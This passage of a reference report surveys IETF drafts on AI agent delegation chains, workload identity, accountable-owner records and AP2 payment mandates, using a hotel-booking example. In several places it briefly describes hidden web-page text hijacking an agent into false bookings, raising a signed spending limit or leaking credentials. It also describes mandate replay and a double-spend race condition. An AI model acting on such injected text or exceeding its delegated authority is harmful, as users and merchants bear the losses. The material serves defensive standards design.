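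ID-JAG relies on single sign-on connections, which many companies already have. Suppose Ana is travelling for work. She logs in through her employer's identity provider, the server that handles staff logins, which the hotel chain's authorization server already trusts for single sign-on. The agent exchanges evidence of Ana's login for a statement signed by the identity provider and addressed to the hotel chain's authorization server. The agent then presents the statement to that authorization server and gets an access token for the booking service.

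The employer is a known organisation that the hotel can contact. But ID-JAG does not specify how the token should name the agent. According to McGuinness, it allows the agent to send its own credential and leaves later profiles to define how that credential is checked and any "act" claim that results. His Actor Profile is meant to supply those rules. Without it or something like it, the hotel could know which employee the request was for but not that an agent made it.

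The arrangement also suits companies better than consumers. If Ana books a holiday, she has no employer's server to confirm her identity, so the hotel would have to trust another provider she uses.

### Signatures from the agents themselves

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that an authorization server assembles the "act" claim alone. The agents that handed over authority don't have to confirm it, and the claim records who they were but not what each one was allowed to do. The June 2026 draft adds a second claim, "delegation_chain", with one record for each handover. For Ana's trip the record would contain:

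- the identifiers of the travel agent and the hotel finder
- the time of the handover
- the permission passed on, "hotels.search"
- a short description, such as "Search hotels for Ana's trip"
- a reference to Ana's original approval
- a signature from the travel agent and one from the authorization server

Several of these fields are optional. The server's signature is REQUIRED, but the agent's is only RECOMMENDED. With both signatures, a compromised server can't invent the handover without the travel agent's key, and the travel agent can't easily deny it. In the dispute over the 1,150-euro room, the record would show that the travel agent had passed on only a search. If an implementer leaves out the agent's signature, the hotel has to rely on the server alone.

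A month later, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined this claim with ID-JAG and four other specifications, without adding a new protocol. The group, which includes Parecki, works at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. Two of the framework's six parts are working group drafts, and the other four are companion proposals that nobody had adopted when it was published.

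In the framework, Ana's agent sends the hotel's authorization server evidence of her login and a precise rule for the actions it is requesting. The server can reply that Ana must approve the request first and supply a link for her to open in her browser. She reads a description in ordinary language and confirms it while the agent checks back for the token. The token contains a signed record of what the screen displayed and how she responded. The sample text is "Add items under $50 to cart". For Ana it could be "Book a trip for under 800 euros", which would record the limit that her original token lacked.

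Only the authorization server signs this record. If Ana later says the screen showed a different figure, the record proves only what the server reported displaying, and she has no signed copy of her own to challenge it with.

### What the hotel still cannot verify

A signature shows that somebody used a particular key. If someone tricks a travel agent into handing over a booking, the agent will sign that handover as it would a genuine one, and the hotel will see a valid chain.

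Two signatures may also come from one company. If the company behind the hotel finder also runs the authorization server that records the finder's handovers, it controls both keys and can sign whatever it likes. None of these drafts requires an agent's identifier to lead to a registered company or a named person. Liu and colleagues require it to lead to a public key, which lets the hotel check a signature but doesn't tell it whom to contact.

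Both proposals describe a single line of agents, but real work often branches. Suppose the travel agent asks three sub-agents to compare hotels and a fourth to book the best one. The token for the booking would list the travel agent and the fourth sub-agent, but none of the other three, even if one had given a false price. McGuinness would give each parallel handover its own token, and Liu and colleagues leave more complicated arrangements to future extensions. Neither draft links the false price to the booking, so an investigator would need other records.

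### Thirty-two drafts and one working group

At an online meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented a list of 32 agent-related Internet-Drafts from the previous six months (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He had compiled it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and sorted the drafts into delegation, agent identity, discovery, audit, and a mixed category of related work. Seven dealt with delegation. Fletcher asked whether the working group should try to combine those seven into one specification or whether it was "way too early", but the minutes don't record an answer.

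One of Fletcher's main concerns was that the seven delegation drafts might duplicate each other. He also wondered whether agent identity could simply use the identifiers that WIMSE, another IETF group, is developing for running software. The minutes mention one partial exception, a proposal for identifying individual running copies of a program. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, suggested that each draft should have to explain its problem and why existing methods can't solve it. Liu and colleagues offer such an explanation in the June draft, arguing that putting the history of every handover into the token exchange standard would burden systems that have no use for it. Despite his worry about duplication, Fletcher thought that agents need something more capable than the existing "sub" and "act" claims.

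Hardt went further and said that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. He is promoting a separate protocol, AAuth, and reported three deployments, with four more on the way. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's chairs, replied that the group could discuss AAuth first and decide later whether it needed a separate group.

Several speakers doubted that the proposals were ready. Fletcher asked how many were in use and how many were AI-generated, and said one draft he had agreed to review turned out to have no substance. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem, and were using different words for the same thing. Pieter Kasselman responded by separating the work by timescale. Some fixes could help existing OAuth systems soon, while replacing the underlying infrastructure might take nearly a decade. He was less hopeful about a shared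 vocabulary, because people start such projects and never finish them.

Shekh-Yusef said he would give priority to drafts that the group has already adopted. For the others, he wants to see discussion on the mailing list and people who intend to implement and deploy them. A safety organisation that doesn't run an authorization server will find it hard to meet the implementation requirement alone, so it would do well to find a company willing to build what it proposes. It could also offer careful reviews, since Fletcher feared that a broader work programme would achieve little if "the same three people" still did all the work.

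Two other objections are easy to foresee, although nobody raises them in the June minutes. The first is that tokens could get too large. By a rough count from the framework's sample, each handover adds about 1,000 characters, or about 1,400 after encoding, mostly for long identifiers and signatures. The rest of the sample token takes about 2,000. Common web servers accept around 8,000 characters in a single header by default, so a fifth handover probably wouldn't fit. The drafts partly address this. McGuinness's draft requires each server to limit the length of chains, and the framework's sample links to its detailed rules instead of including them.

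The second is that a full chain exposes a company's internal structure. The hotel would learn which suppliers the travel company uses, and a rival could learn the same from a leaked token. The June version of the actor-chain draft (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) addresses this with three levels of disclosure: the full chain, a subset of it, or the actor alone. Each level comes in a "declared" and a "verified" form. Disclosing less would let the travel company keep its business relationships private, but a hotel that receives only the actor's name can't trace the rest of the chain without help from somebody who has it.

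### The Vienna meeting and the new charter

The group met again on 23 and 24 July 2026 at IETF 126 in Vienna. The IETF (2026) lists presentations on ID-JAG, use cases for agents, and "Clustering of OAuth WG Work", which suggests the sorting continued. The titles don't show whether the group decided to combine or adopt any of the agent drafts.

One of the presentations had the same title as a draft by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*. The draft describes situations in which agents need permission and looks for what OAuth lacks in each, which is close to the problem statement Hjelm had asked for. The 25 August revision was still named as an individual draft, so the group had apparently not adopted it a month after the Vienna meeting. The next full meeting, IETF 127, is scheduled for November 2026.

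The group's new charter may matter as much as any single draft, because it determines what the group may work on. A proposed IETF version includes an item called "Complex Delegation", under which the group would develop ways to chain identity and authorization when agents act across several organisations. Cooley (2026), the IETF area director responsible for the group, revised the item after a mailing list discussion in May. The item covers how authority moves between organisations but does not cover who is responsible for an agent. The new charter was still pending in the June minutes, and commenting on the mailing list was one way to influence its wording.

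### Sample wording for a verifiable chain

The following text is this reference's own.

> (1) When an authorization server issues an access token that lets an agent act for a user, the token MUST identify the user and the agent as separate parties. (2) When an authorization server issues a token based on an earlier one, it MUST keep every actor that the earlier token identifies, in the same order, or refuse the request. It MAY replace an earlier actor's identifier with a reference that it can resolve later. (3) An authorization server MUST NOT add an agent to a token unless it has a record of the person or organisation that operates the agent. The token MUST show where a resource server can ask for that information. (4) A resource server MUST be able to verify who recorded each handover without having to trust the agent that presents the token.

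The first clause would remove a choice that Jones and colleagues leave to the authorization server. It would not cover an agent that logs in with Ana's password, because such an agent never requests this kind of token.

The second clause follows McGuinness, except that he forbids any change to earlier entries. The exception for references is meant to answer the objection about internal structure. The travel company could hide a supplier's name from the hotel, but its server would have to be able to recover the name in a dispute.

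None of the drafts contains the third clause. The Internet-Draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) comes close by defining a principal as "the human (or other ultimately-accountable entity)" for whom an agent acts. In this case that would be Ana, who did not know that the hotel finder existed, so the third clause specifies the operator instead. This clause will probably meet the most resistance, because someone has to keep the record accurate and decide who may see it.

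The fourth clause doesn't prescribe a method, which is in line with Bradner's guidance on MUST. McGuinness's receipts could satisfy it, and so could the signed records that Liu and colleagues propose, provided the hotel has a trustworthy way to get the keys needed to check the signatures.

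## Workload identity standards and the agent without a user

In the OAuth drafts, someone like Ana approves what an agent may do. Many agents run without such a person. Suppose the hotel runs a pricing agent every night that compares competitors' rates and changes the hotel's own, without an employee asking for any particular change. One night it lists a 900-euro suite at 9 euros, and forty people book it by morning. The hotel needs to know which program changed the price and who is responsible for that program. Workload identity standards can identify the program, but they contain very little about who is responsible for it.

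### How a program gets an identity

Companies often give programs like this a fixed API key. With workload identity, the agent instead receives a credential when it starts, and a thief who copies the credential also needs a private key that the agent keeps to itself. A widely used specification for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). For the pricing agent it would work roughly like this:

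1. The hotel's computing platform starts the agent.
2. An identity service checks what the platform knows about the agent, such as which machine and which program file it is running from.
3. If the details match the hotel's records, the service issues a credential that contains the name "spiffe://hotel.example/night-pricing" and a public key. The agent holds the matching private key.
4. The agent calls the rate database and uses its private key to prove that the credential is its own.
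5. The database checks the identity service's signature on the credential, and then the agent's proof.
6. Before the credential expires, the identity service repeats its check and issues a new one.

The agent can give its proof while opening an encrypted connection, or attach a signed proof token to each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes proof tokens that name the intended recipient, expire quickly and carry a unique number, so that the recipient can reject a copy. SPIFFE also offers a simpler credential that lacks this protection and works for whoever holds it.

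The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group is standardising the same model to work across platforms, but has not yet published a finished standard. Its charter covers the identity of running software and explicitly excludes personal identity, according to API Evangelist. A proposal to put an employee's name into a WIMSE credential would therefore be out of scope, whatever its merits.

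### What the agent draft requires

Kasselman and his co-authors, who work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, treat an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools. They define no new protocol. Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that engineers already have most of the standards they need but lack a plan for fitting them together.

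The plan is a stack in which each layer depends on the one below. From bottom to top, the layers are the agent's identifier, credentials, the process that issues them, authentication, authorization, and monitoring. Policy and compliance apply to every layer. The table shows how far version 03, from July 2026, goes toward tracing an agent to a person.

| Subject | Rule in version 03 | Person it leads to |
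|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Each agent MUST have exactly one | None |
| Agent acting for a user | The "sub" claim identifies the user, and the service MUST take it into account | The user |
| Agent acting for a system | The "sub" claim identifies the system, which may be a scheduled job or another agent | None, unless someone has recorded who runs that system |
| Agent acting on its own authority | The agent gets a token with its own credentials | None |
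| Human approval | The authorization server MAY decide that a request needs the user's confirmation | The user, if there is one |
| Audit log | It MUST record the agent, and the user or system "when present" | The user, if there is one |
| Policy on what the agent may do | Out of scope | None |

The draft therefore requires a link to a person only when a user has delegated authority. It has no field for an operator or an owner in any of these cases. Kasselman and colleagues do say that implementers SHOULD ensure "accountable governance" but leave its meaning to each company.

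A log that follows every rule would record the pricing agent's identifier, the rate database, the price change, the time, and the decision to allow the change. It would also record any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later revocation. The name "hotel.example" in the identifier suggests which company to ask, but the night manager could not find out from the log which employee can switch the agent off.

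The rules on human approval are stricter in that the agent MUST NOT treat a click in its own chat window as sufficient. If Ana clicks yes there to confirm a booking, the authorization server still has to confirm it with her, for example by sending a notification to her phone. This protects Ana from an agent that misreports what she agreed to, but only when the server has decided that the request needs confirmation. It doesn't help with the pricing agent, which has no user to ask, and the draft does not suggest asking an owner instead.

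The phone notification also works poorly halfway through a task, because the protocol behind it is designed for the agent to start the exchange. Lombardo points to a newer draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, which lets the service being called require further approval for a particular operation. The hotel could set its rate database to require approval for any price cut above 50%, but it would still need a record of whom to ask.

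### The "shopping list" and the first reviews

Kasselman and three of his co-authors presented the draft to the WIMSE group at an online meeting on 3 June 2026, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). Kasselman argued that AI is software and that people tend to invent unnecessary protocols for it. Participants responded warmly. Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, said that every conversation with large companies turned to how agents should authenticate, and he asked for specific examples of delegation.

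Yaron Sheffer's answer was "a definite yes", but he also said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He couldn't tell when WIMSE was enough on its own, when OAuth was enough, or how the two worked together. Another participant wanted the draft to cover chains of several agents and state the actual requirements. Version 03, a month later, has two sentences on agents that call other agents and never mentions the "act" claim. It recommends that operators be able to reconstruct a whole chain across services but doesn't set a format for doing so. Reece argues that existing mechanisms suit a single organisation and a few handovers, but cannot properly verify authority that agents keep passing on.

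Sheffer also suggested two tiers in a written review he sent the same day, which Bu (2026) quoted in full in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. When one program calls another inside the same company and nobody has delegated anything, a WIMSE credential would be enough. OAuth would be used only when the request has to carry someone's authority. This would make the draft easier to implement, but it would put the pricing agent in the tier without an OAuth token. A rule that attached an owner only to OAuth tokens would then miss the agents that most need an owner.

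Three other comments in the review bear on safety:

- The language model MUST NOT have access to the agent's credentials, because hidden text in a web page could trick the model into revealing or misusing them.
- When a company retires an agent, its identifier should stay on record for investigators, and the draft should discuss where and for how long.
- Human approval needs a different threat model from an ordinary login, since the main worry is an agent that exceeds its authority rather than an outside attacker.

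Version 03 contains the rule about credentials, worded as a MUST NOT, but nothing on retired identifiers. The first comment shows how quickly a reviewer with a clear security argument can get a firm rule into a draft at this stage, although Sheffer was well known to the group and was helping to finish its other documents.

Support was more mixed at the Vienna meeting in July, according to the IETF minutes. Engineers from several companies backed adoption. One participant objected that the draft conflates its definitions, and another asked for it to separate agents from workloads. A third didn't believe that all agents are workloads and asked whether software with only a client name and a fixed secret would count. An agent running on a home laptop may well have only those credentials, with no platform to attest to its identity.

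Justin Richer, who co-chairs the WIMSE group with Kasselman, said he would soon issue a call for adoption. The IETF's status page, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as adopted by WIMSE and replaced by a group document, "draft-ietf-wimse-aims". Changes to the text now need the group's consensus, so Kasselman and colleagues can no longer decide alone whether to add an owner.

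### One name for the software or one for each running copy

Suppose the travel company runs a separate copy of its agent for each of 4,000 customers at once. Hidden text on a web page takes over one copy, which starts a sub-agent and begins to make false bookings. If all the copies share a name, the hotel can only block every customer or none. If each copy has its own identifier, called an instance identifier, the hotel can block only the hijacked one, and an investigator can separate its requests from the others in the log.

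OAuth and WIMSE engineers discussed this at a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that they examined the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers, and she admits that the field has not always been precise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or one instance of it. She gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what information a service needs when it deals with the sub-agent.

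The WIMSE documents show the same uncertainty. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defined a workload as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose", which suggests one identity per copy. By the Vienna meeting, the document also distinguished between a workload and a workload instance. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier for each agent, but do not say whether 4,000 copies count as one agent or 4,000.

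OAuth has a similar gap on platforms where a single client identifier covers many agents running at once. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) would add an identifier for each instance, details of its platform, model and runtime environment, and rules for agents that start sub-agents. A separate component that can attest to the agent would supply these details, so the hotel would not have to rely on the agent to report them accurately.

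Sub-agents make the problem harder because they may have no credential of their own. In Vienna, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from the parent. Lombardo asked how they could share a credential that requires proof of a private key, and Parecki said OAuth has ways to prevent sharing. Both points hold if the sub-agent runs on another company's machine. But a sub-agent inside the parent's own program can have the program sign requests for it, and the hotel would see valid proof from the parent.

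Instance identifiers also have drawbacks. A copy may run for only a few seconds, and its identifier is of little use afterwards unless somebody recorded which software the copy belonged to. If a copy that serves only Ana used the same identifier at every website, that identifier could also be used to track her. Flanagan worries about this kind of linking. A new identifier for each task would reduce the risk, but the travel company would still need to be able to trace each one to the software and its owner.

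### The case against naming a person

One good reason engineers leave people out of workload identity is that many programs have no user. Backups and price updates run on a schedule, often for years after the person who set them up has left. If a standard required a user's name, companies would probably fill the field with a generic administrator account or the name of whoever installed the program. That would give an investigator a false lead, which may be worse than an empty field.

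They also want to keep identity separate from policy. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide with contributors from Google, Amazon, Meta and IBM, calls the two "deliberately decoupled", with identity establishing who the agent is and policy setting what it may do. This separation lets the hotel lower the pricing agent's maximum discount without issuing a new credential, and the rate database doesn't have to interpret the rules of every company whose agents call it. Kasselman and colleagues leave policy out of their draft because it depends on each company's circumstances and risks. Sheffer doubts that this is reason enough. He thinks the decision should depend on whether organisations need a common policy format to work together, as they may when agents cross company boundaries.

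Flanagan adds a privacy argument. A service can check that an agent has permission to do something without identifying who gave it. The rate database doesn't need an employee's name to check whether the pricing agent may change a price.

These are strong arguments against requiring a user and against putting permissions into an identifier, but they don't rule out recording an owner. An agent has an owner whether or not it has a user, and recording that owner doesn't change what the agent may do.

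### A registered owner

Kalyanasundaram (2026), in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, argues that agents should have an owner. He criticises shared service accounts, a common way of identifying agents, because they have no designated owner and no expiry. Workload identity is a better foundation, but on its own it identifies the service more than the party the service acts for. He wants companies to keep workload identity and combine it with tokens that carry delegation.

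He considers it non-negotiable that every agent has a unique identity and a "liable owner". The company would record the owner when it registers the agent, and would check from time to time that the agent still has one. It could store the owner as a field in SCIM, a protocol for managing staff accounts, so that an administrator could list every agent a team owns. When the company retires an agent, it would also remove the identities of any sub-agents derived from it.

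This position paper reports no trial of the scheme, and its author works for the identity-software company WSO2. But the Coalition for Secure AI also supports the idea. It wants companies to keep a registry of agents that includes ownership and contact information, and says all agents SHOULD be registered whatever their level of risk.

The number of agents may be the main practical problem. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry report that puts non-human identities at about 144 for every human one. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 144,000 non-human identities, although most would be ordinary programs and keys. Nobody could enter that many owners by hand, so the system that deploys an agent would have to fill in the owner field, probably with the name of the team that deployed it.

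Kalyanasundaram accepts "the human or team accountable" for the agent, but a team is a weaker choice than a person because its mailbox may go unread all night. A single named employee, however, may be on holiday or may take the blame for a manager's decision. The hotel mainly needs someone on duty with the power to stop the agent. Calling this person "liable" is also too strong, because a field in a company directory does not determine legal liability.

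Sheffer notes in his review that workload identity suits programs that a company builds and runs itself better than agents it buys or rents from vendors. If a vendor runs the hotel's pricing agent, the hotel may have no control over the agent's credentials, and each company could name the other as the owner. A standard would have to specify one of them, and the vendor is the better choice for urgent contact because it can stop the software.

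A company's registry is normally closed to outsiders. If the pricing agent floods a competitor's website with requests, the competitor can't look up the agent's owner in the hotel's registry. An owner field helps other organisations only if something in the agent's credential or token points to that field.

### Sample wording for an accountable-owner field

The wording below is this reference's own.

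> (1) An organisation that issues credentials to an agent MUST keep a record of the agent's accountable owner. The record MUST name the organisation that operates the agent and a person or staffed role with the power to stop it. (2) The agent's credentials, and any access token that it obtains on its own authority, MUST contain a reference to this record and MUST NOT contain an individual's name or contact details. (3) A service that receives the reference MUST be able to use it to message the owner. The operator MAY deliver the message without revealing who the owner is. (4) The issuer MUST NOT renew an agent's credentials if the record has had no current owner for 30 days. (5) A sub-agent MUST have its own record or refer to the record of the agent that started it. The operator MUST keep each record for as long as it keeps the agent's audit logs.

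For the pricing agent, a token might contain this, where "owner_ref" is an invented name for the new field:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotel.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://hotel.example/night-pricing",
  "scope": "rates.write",
  "owner_ref": "https://hotel.example/agent-owners/7f3a"
}
```

The "sub" claim names the agent itself, since there is no user. The reference extends the operator record proposed for delegated tokens to agents that act alone. Because the reference contains no personal details, it should be easier to reconcile with WIMSE's charter. Kasselman and colleagues already allow credentials to carry additional attributes, so adding the reference would not require a new kind of credential.

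The fourth clause will probably draw the most objections. Because credentials must be renewed regularly, it can use each renewal to make companies keep the record up to date, but an important program could stop because someone in another department left and nobody replaced them. The 30 days are meant to give the company time to appoint a new owner. A working group might prefer a warning followed by reduced permissions.

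The fifth clause includes Sheffer's request about retired agents. Without it, the hotel could delete the pricing agent's record the morning after the mistake, leaving investigators with an identifier that no longer matches any record.

Where to propose the text also matters. WIMSE's draft on credential formats was already in its final round of group comments in July 2026, so a new mandatory field there would come late. The newly adopted agent draft is a more realistic place, but version 03 was labelled Informational, so it was not on the standards track. Sheffer pointed out that words such as MUST are unusual in Informational documents and asked the authors to decide what status they wanted. Safety participants have an interest in that decision because an owner requirement would carry more weight in a standard or a formal best-practice document.

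## Limits on what an agent may do and for how long

The hotel can use an owner record to find out whom to call after a bad booking. A limit on the agent's authority can prevent the booking, but Ana's token had no place for her 800-euro limit. Payments are a good test case for such limits because a computer can check a price against a maximum. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The protocol turns a user's instructions into mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Early accounts such as Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has Checkout Mandates and Payment Mandates instead, and covers purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

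### Ana's limit as a signed mandate

Suppose Ana wants a hotel room for at most 800 euros and leaves her travel agent to find one. Besides the agent and the hotel, AP2 involves a credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds her card, and the hotel's payment processor. It also needs a "trusted surface", a screen that shows Ana what she is approving and that no language model may control. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes roughly these steps:

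1. The travel agent drafts two open mandates, which set conditions for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet. The open Checkout Mandate lists acceptable hotels and rooms, and the open Payment Mandate contains the price limit. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The trusted surface shows Ana the contents. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
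3. Ana leaves. The agent picks a room for 620 euros, and the hotel signs a description of the booking.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this booking and signs them with its own private key. Each contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the hotel's description and another of Ana's open mandate.
5. The agent sends both Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the 620 euros against Ana's limit and issues a payment token.
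6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the hotel, which checks them and asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The hotel and the payment processor return signed receipts.

Without the agent's key and the link to the Checkout Mandate, Ana's open Payment Mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 80000 },
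    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "hotel_1", "name": "Hotel Example" } ] }
  ],
  "exp": 1791396000
}
```

The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its own examples gives a maximum of 100.50. An implementer who followed that example and wrote 800.00 would limit Ana to 8 euros. The documentation gives no unit for a separate constraint on total spending, and a mistake there could let an agent spend 100 times too much.

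Each party checks a different part of the purchase:

| Party | What it checks | Would it stop a 950-euro booking? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted surface | That Ana has seen and approved the limits | No, it has finished before the agent finds a room |
| Hotel | That the booking matches what it signed, and that the hotel and room are on Ana's lists | No, the price limit is in the other mandate |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Price, payee and any limit on the total | Yes |
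| Hotel's payment processor | That the payment token belongs to this booking | Possibly, if the token contains the Payment Mandates |

Suppose the only room left costs 950 euros and the agent tries to book it despite the 800-euro limit. The credential provider compares 95,000 cents with the limit of 80,000 and has to refuse. It returns a signed receipt with an error, and the agent gets no payment token. If the agent instead wrote 800 euros in the mandate for the 950-euro room, the token should cover only 800 euros, and the hotel would be 150 euros short.

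The error code "invalid_mandate" ends the attempt, while "unresolved_constraint" can bring Ana back to approve the 950 euros herself. The two codes' definitions overlap, so two wallets could treat the same overspend differently.

The refusal doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop hidden text from tricking a language model. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires every check to run in deterministic code, even when a language model handles the rest of a company's role. NIST's tenets call for this separation of policy from the agent's decisions.

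However, a hotel that processes its own payments could see that Ana would pay up to 800 euros and price the room accordingly. In one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent signs Ana's mandate with its own key after she approves it, so the hotel has to trust that company to be honest about her consent.

The signatures also don't protect the information that the agent used to draft the mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a threat analysis of version 0.2, calls the manipulation of this information "pre-signing context poisoning" and scores it at 7.2 out of 10, making it one of eight high-risk threats among the 48 listed. Hidden text in a hotel listing, for example, might lead Ana's agent to draft a limit of 1,800 euros. Every later check would then pass, and her only protection would be to read the screen carefully. The scores assume no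 added defences, and the demonstrations ran on a testbed because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed.

AP2 also lets the user limit how long a mandate lasts. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates expire after an hour, but the expiry field is optional.

The hotel finder, a sub-agent, could not use Ana's mandate because it lacks the travel agent's private key. This would have prevented the 1,150-euro booking if the hotel had accepted payment only through AP2. But the travel agent can't give the hotel finder a smaller mandate of its own, because AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

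### Using one mandate twice

A valid mandate can do harm if someone uses it more than once. Software often repeats a request when it gets no reply, and a mandate can also leak through a log file. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) examined AP2 before version 0.2. They found that it did not require whoever checks a mandate to accept it only once, and did not strictly check that a mandate was used only for the merchant or task it was issued for.

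Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, propose a checkpoint between the agent and the merchant. Each mandate contains a random number that the checkpoint records on first use, so it can reject a second use. The mandate also contains a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, which the checkpoint compares with the actual request. In a simulation, the checkpoint blocked all 5,000 attacks and a verifier without these checks blocked none. That verifier had no way to detect these attacks, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The timing result is more useful. The checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, though on a simulated workload.

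Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay, but it places the strictest duty on the wrong party, the agent, which AP2 itself treats as a potential attacker. After an agent has presented an open mandate, it MUST NOT present another until it has received a rejection. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors could enforce this rule, but the specification says only that they MAY reject overlapping mandates. AP2 also suggests putting ordinary code between the language model and the agent's signing key, which would help if the operator built it properly. Aviv and colleagues instead make it a security requirement that whoever checks a closed mandate reject a second use.

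Even a verifier that intends to reject a second use can fail if two requests arrive together. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, reports 14 flaws in AP2's sample code for version 0.2. In one of them, the server checks whether anyone has used a payment token and then, in a separate step, marks it as used. If two copies of the server both check before either marks the token, both accept it. Louck tested this with gaps of different lengths between the two steps:

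| Setup | Trials in which the token paid twice |
|---|---|
| One server process | 0% |
| Two processes, gap of 0.1 milliseconds | 30% |
| Two processes, gap of 2 milliseconds | 57% |
| Two processes with synchronised timing | 100% |
| Shared store that checks and marks in one step | 0% (200 trials) |

The tests used sample code, so they don't show that any bank or wallet has this flaw. But companies often start from sample code, and according to Louck the same race condition is in both the Python and Go versions. The fix is a standard database operation.

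### Detailed permissions for other services

Most services have no equivalent of a payment mandate and rely on broad scopes such as "hotels.book". In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that MCP and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) also standardise only broad scopes.

OAuth has had a more precise alternative since 2023. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), by Torsten Lodderstedt, Justin Richer and Brian Campbell, let a client describe the permission it wants in a structured field called "authorization_details". For Ana's hotel, the field might contain:

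```json
[
  {
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "actions": ["book"],
    "locations": ["https://booking.hotel.example"],
    "check_in": "2026-11-12",
    "nights": 3,
    "max_price": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "800.00" }
  }
]
```

The authorization server can show Ana these details and put them in the token, and the booking service can then refuse a room that costs 950 euros. The RFC standardises the container and a few common fields, but each service has to define the rest. The "hotel_booking" type and its price field are made up for this example. If every hotel chain defined its own format, Ana's agent would have to support hundreds of them, and many developers would go back to "hotels.book". A shared format for common actions such as booking, paying and sending messages would do more for safety than another general container.

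Another OAuth working group draft, *Transaction Tokens*, covers what happens after the hotel accepts a request. The booking service may need to call internal services for room inventory, pricing and email. If it forwards Ana's access token to all of them, any of them could use it to book another room. Instead, the hotel's systems can exchange the access token for a transaction token that lasts minutes or less and contains the details of this one request, such as the room, the price and an identifier for the transaction. An internal service that receives a token for room 214 at 620 euros can refuse to charge 950. The hotel can use the identifier to find every step of the transaction in its logs.

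Transaction tokens work only inside one trust domain, which usually means one company. They would limit the damage from a hijacked agent running inside the hotel's systems, but they don't restrict what Ana's agent, which runs outside those systems, may request.

### Passing on less authority

Attenuation can be stated exactly. Let P be the set of actions that a token permits and E its expiry time. A child token, which someone derives from a parent token, must satisfy two conditions:

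> P(child) ⊆ P(parent)
>
> E(child) ≤ E(parent)

The first condition is that the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's, and the second is that the child expires no later than the parent. If every handover meets both conditions, the last agent in a chain of any length can never do more than the first, or act for longer.

Suppose the travel agent may search for hotels and book any room up to 800 euros until 18:00. It could pass on these permissions:

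| Child token for the hotel finder | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Search until 14:10 | Yes |
| Search, and book up to 500 euros, until 18:00 | Yes |
| Book up to 900 euros until 14:10 | No, the parent doesn't permit a booking at 850 euros |
| Search until 20:00 | No, it outlasts the parent |
| Search and cancel bookings until 14:10 | No, the parent can't cancel |

When an agent exchanges one token for another, an authorization server can ensure that the new token's permissions are narrower, provided it can compare the two sets. Numbers and times are easy to compare, but scope strings are harder. For example, "hotels.manage" might include cancellations at one hotel but not at another, and a server without that information can't determine whether the new token is narrower.

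Some token formats enforce attenuation cryptographically. With Macaroons, which Zhou and Zhang mention, an agent can add restrictions to a token but cannot remove earlier ones. But cryptography doesn't ensure that those restrictions are sensible. Several research systems use a language model to match permissions to the task, so a model's mistake could still give a sub-agent more permissions than it needs.

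### Three permitted purchases and one broken budget

Ana probably means that the whole trip should cost at most 800 euros. Suppose her agent's token permits any single purchase of up to 800 euros, and the agent books a hotel for 620 euros, a train for 240 and a hire car for 310. Each purchase is within the limit, but together they cost 1,170 euros.

Attenuation doesn't limit total spending. If the travel agent gives three sub-agents a limit of 400 euros each, every child token is narrower than the parent, but together the sub-agents can spend 1,200 euros. In general, n tokens with a limit of L each allow total spending of up to n × L. The travel agent could instead split the 800 euros, giving each sub-agent about 266. This would keep spending within the total without further checks, but no sub-agent could book the 620-euro hotel, even if the other two spent nothing.

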